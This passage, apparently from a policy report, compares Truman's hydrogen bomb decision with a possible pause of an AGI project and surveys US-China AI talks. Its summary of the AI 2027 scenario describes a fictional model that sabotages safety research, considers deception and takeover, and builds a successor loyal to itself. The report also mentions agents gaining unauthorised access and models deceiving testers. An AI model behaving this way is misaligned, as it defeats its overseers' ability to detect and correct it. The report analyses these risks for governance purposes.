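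The members' reasons were partly moral. The bomb's power had no obvious limit, so it would mainly be useful for destroying cities. Six of them wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

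The committee also considered what would happen if the Soviet Union went ahead. The six argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could answer an attack with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test without inspections. The restraint they recommended therefore did not depend entirely on Soviet goodwill.

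Three of the five atomic energy commissioners also opposed the programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, replied that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Truman appointed a committee of three senior officials, who recommended going ahead. At a meeting of about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, he asked them whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he said the United States had no choice. That day he announced that work would continue on "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", and in March he approved an urgent programme.

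The United States carried out its first full test in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful design that used some fusion in August 1953, and a bomb comparable to the American one in November 1955. Soviet scientists had started working on the problem before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, who led much of that work, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on.

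But the physicist Herbert York, who had worked on the American bomb, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have held back until it detected a Soviet test and still caught up quickly. Both men may be right. Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build the weapon, but he also needed to know how much the United States would lose by being second.

Falling behind a rival could do a country much more harm with AGI than with the hydrogen bomb. Atomic bombs could still deter a country that had hydrogen bombs, whereas the first country with superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' computers and weapons before they caught up. If so, a country that halted its project until it detected a rival's success would act too late. But an AGI project that had found signs of deception in its system could argue that the system might escape its makers' control, an argument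 Truman's advisers could not make about the hydrogen bomb.

### The committee in "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, imagines a decision much like the one in this report's invented case. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has built Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. In October 2027, someone leaks a memo about signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. After a public outcry, the government sets up a ten-person Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives.

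The evidence is alarming but circumstantial. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to its internal workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools for detecting its thoughts suggest that it often considers deception and AI takeover. Some members want to stop using Agent-4 while researchers investigate. Others object that the tools could be wrong and that China's leading project is only two months behind.

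The story then has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after some quick fixes. The fixes hide the problem, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to it, and a few years later AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes 8–2 to slow down. Researchers find proof that Agent-4 was deceiving them, shut it down and build more transparent models. The government also gives OpenBrain other American companies' computing power, which helps it stay in the race. Humanity survives, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

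The story illustrates how two votes could decide the matter, but both endings are invented, so it is not evidence of what would follow from either choice. It also makes the pause easier than it might be in reality, because the slowdown soon produces proof of deception and the government finds spare computing power to protect the lead. A real committee might investigate for months and still not know whether the model had deceived anyone.

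Exercises with real people could show how players decide when the outcome isn't scripted. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing workshop for present and future decision-makers. Facilitators found that races made the games less stable and that players often reached international agreements, which did not always hold. These findings are mainly the facilitators' observations rather than a count of decisions to halt, so they are weak evidence about what officials would do in a real crisis.

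### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks, which could make a matching pause less unrealistic. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

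The channel could save time if an American project found a dangerous fault, because a president would already know whom to call and could propose a matching pause the same day. It could also help prevent panic if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers. But by mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

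Each government would also need to hear about incidents from its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require major developers to report serious incidents, then agree which incidents to report to each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not necessarily a model that deceives its testers while staying within its developer's systems.

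Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency reported that Xi had called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But the understanding on military AI does not appear in any written statement from the meeting (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and would not require either side to stop training a dangerous model.

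It is unclear how far the dialogue has progressed. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. In early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the talks, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

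Prominent Chinese experts have rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", Free Press Journal reported. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This leaves room for a narrower agreement, in which both countries would stop if tests produced certain results. Gao does not speak for the government, and the two countries would first have to agree on the tests.

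The United States and China may be able to start work on shared tests. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent says he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If Chinese engineers could run an American test on their own models and find the same fault, they would have better evidence of the fault than a warning from a rival that might be bluffing. The Americans could share the test without handing over the model, though a good test might still reveal something about how the model works.

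Each government would need to monitor the other's large data centres, through inspections or technology built into the chips, because tests alone would not show whether the other side had stopped. Verification would help most with the longer fixes in the example, because a government is unlikely to spend twelve months trusting a promise it cannot check. It would also help with the shorter ones, since reliable information that a rival had paused would remove the fear that drives the leader to cut safety in the race model.

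Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump had more freedom to hold talks because he was confident in the American lead. A project that waits until it has lost its lead may therefore find it harder to persuade the president to negotiate, and have less time to do so.
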